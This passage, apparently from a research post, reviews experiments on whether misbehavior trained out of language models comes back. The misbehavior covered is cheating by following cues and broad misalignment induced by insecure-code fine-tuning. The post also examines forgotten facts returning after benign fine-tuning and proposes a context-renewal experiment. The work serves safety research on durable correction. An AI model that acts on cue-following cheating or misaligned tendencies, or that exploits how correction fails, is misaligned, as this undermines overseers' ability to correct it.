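All four methods reduced cue following to well below the original model's 26.1 percent, so they did more than undo the cheating. PEARL had the best results at every stage, possibly because a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning soon stops producing bad answers, which leaves little error to learn from. Starting the model partway through a bad answer brings the error back, much as moving a rat to a new chamber brings back some fear that further extinction can reduce. The parallel is only suggestive, because PEARL changes how much of the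 answer is already written and leaves the setting of the question the same.

In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples. A low rate of bad behavior can be misleading, however. In the same model, a method that directly raised the loss on cheating examples cut cue following to 0.6 percent, but the model then answered only 0.7 percent of the cued questions correctly. Cue following fell because the model could hardly answer the questions at all.

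The rise after unrelated training may reflect the original model's tendency to follow misleading cues rather than a return of the trained cheating. The extra training could have weakened the effect of suppression and moved the model back toward that tendency. Gupta and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning increased cue following after consistency training, but it also did so in the original model.

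### Was the relearning unusually fast?

He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on Betley's insecure code, after which 29.5 percent of its answers to his eight questions were misaligned. No single cue triggered this behavior, so they used 500 general questions with safe answers to suppress it. They also tried 6,000 examples of secure code, a method from earlier work. They then fine-tuned the corrected models on the insecure code again. The first row below appears to show the original model's first training on this code.

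| Treatment before the insecure code | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised, safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

PEARL's misalignment was also below 1.5 percent at every stage when three other models judged the answers. This check matters because PEARL's training used scores from the original judge model, which could have made its low rates misleading.

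Misalignment rose more slowly in the corrected models than in the untreated one, so these results show no sign of rapid reacquisition. But the corrections did not necessarily erase the earlier learning. The safe answers may have made the models more resistant to insecure code, which could hide any tendency to relearn the behavior faster.

A better comparison would give the original model the same 500 safe answers and then train it on the insecure code for the first time. If models that had once been misaligned still learned faster, some trace of the first training must have survived. The comparison should also control for answer length, which accounted for much of the apparently rapid recovery in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

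Training on unrelated reasoning problems hardly affected this broader misalignment. In models corrected with supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent. So a behavior that returns easily when a model sees its original training data again may stay suppressed under other kinds of fine-tuning.

### Similar wording can bring back forgotten facts

Sometimes harmless training does bring back what a model seemed to have lost. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied this with unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific information from a model. Their main experiment used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn everything about ten of them, and then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions:

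- The same-topic set asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the questions about the forgotten names.

Yoon and colleagues measured how similar two sentences were by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer sentence.

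The average similarity to the questions about the forgotten names was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

The same-form questions brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one case they restored names after a few training steps, while the same-topic questions restored none even after many. This happened even though only the same-topic examples contained the forgotten names. The names that came back must therefore have survived somewhere in the weights.

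An earlier benchmark had found that the topic of the later training text mattered most in bringing back trained-out behavior. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so some models had taken more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even training on meaningless filler text restored about as much as training on text about Harry Potter.

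The importance of wording fits the formula for how a small training step on one prompt affects another, which depends on how much their gradients overlap. Yoon and colleagues measured gradients in the unlearned model and found that those of the forgotten questions aligned much better with those of the same-form examples than with those of the same-topic examples. Unlearning may have suppressed a particular way of answering, which the same-form examples then restored.

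Yoon and colleagues also found that rewording the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return. This resembles extinction in several contexts, although their test changed the model's weights and not just the prompt. These results are about facts, and a tendency to give harmful answers may behave differently. But they are a reason for developers to be careful with later training data that looks like the old harmful examples, even if its content is harmless.

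### Suppressed output and surviving representations

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such traces last. They used an artificial grammar so that they would know every rule behind a sequence. Each sequence begins as one symbol, which expands into two others. Each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. A symbol can expand in any of several equivalent ways, much as a sentence can use different synonyms.

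A small network first learned the complete grammar. Luo and colleagues then deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the rest. The network soon stopped using the deleted rules when generating sequences. But when Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted equivalent, the network's internal state hardly changed. It still treated the two as synonyms, and it lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

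The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, η. If every step moves a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If the steps vary randomly in direction, it typically moves only about η√t. To move a distance d, the weight therefore needs

t = d/η steps in the first case, and t = (d/η)² steps in the second.

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change happen three times sooner and a random one nine times sooner. The loss of the deleted rules from the output fit the steady pattern, and the loss of their representations fit the random one. This suggests that the training data steadily suppresses the behavior, while random variation between batches of examples slowly degrades the representations that support it.

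Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a network trained on English and French. When they continued training it on English alone, it stopped producing French well before 100 steps. When they reintroduced French soon afterward, the network recovered it immediately, which resembles rapid reacquisition. Relearning was much less effective after the representations of French had begun to decay, so longer suppression made a difference, unlike longer extinction in the rats that relearned their fear of a chamber. The separation appeared only in some cases in larger models trained to stop using certain code formatting styles.

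The same study provides evidence against renewal. If suppression were limited to text that follows the permitted rules, a sequence built from deleted rules should still make another deleted expansion likely. Luo and colleagues measured the loss on the last symbol of such sequences. The loss rose as soon as the network began to avoid the deleted rules, and kept rising. French text followed by more French gave a similar result. Suppression had spread to contexts absent from the fine-tuning data.

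These results are evidence against a full return of the old behavior, but a partial return is still possible. In that case, a deleted expansion would be more likely after deleted rules than after permitted ones, even if both probabilities had fallen. A test would compare the same deleted expansion in the two contexts. The grammar also chose each expansion at random, so one deleted rule was no cue that another would follow. A coding prompt is a much better cue for what a model learned from insecure code, and might bring back more of it.

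### Separating missing coverage from context-gated inhibition

A trained-out behavior may return in its old context because the corrective data didn't cover that context. If the data covered chat but not code, for example, the behavior could persist in code without any mechanism that suppresses it in chat and releases it elsewhere.

On Bouton's account, by contrast, correction adds an inhibition that works best in the context where it was made. Both explanations predict that a behavior learned in code and corrected in chat could return in code, so the ABA design can't distinguish between them.

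The AAB design can, because it corrects the behavior in the same context where the model learned it. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a model to give harmful answers to questions in one format, such as a Python template.
2. Test how often they give harmful answers in a second format that the training did not include, such as a letter.
3. Correct half of the copies with harmless answers to the same questions, still in the Python template, until harmful answers in that format are rare.
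4. Test all the copies again in both formats.

If the correction spreads from the template to the letter as fully as the harmful behavior did, the log-odds of a harmful answer should fall by about the same amount in both formats. Suppose the rates before correction are 60 percent in the template and 40 percent in the letter, and correction reduces the template rate to 0.5 percent. The same fall in log-odds would reduce the letter rate to about 0.2 percent. If the letter rate fell only to 5 percent, the correction would have spread less fully than the behavior. The lack of letters in the correction training could not easily explain this, because the harmful training did not include letters either.

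A result like this would support the idea that inhibition depends on context, but it would not show that the inhibition works like Bouton's AND gate. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can also produce AAB renewal if the template itself comes to suppress harmful answers. To check for this, the researcher could train a second harmful behavior separately and test whether the template weakens it too, as Bouton and King did with fear of a light.

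He and colleagues nearly ran the AAB experiment when they corrected their misaligned model with secure code. The model had also learned the behavior from code, and the test used everyday questions. Misaligned answers fell from 29.5 to 4.6 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent in the original model, so most of the correction carried over. The remaining difference of about three percentage points could be a small renewal effect, or the correction may have been incomplete in code too. Counting how often the corrected model still wrote insecure code would help distinguish these explanations.
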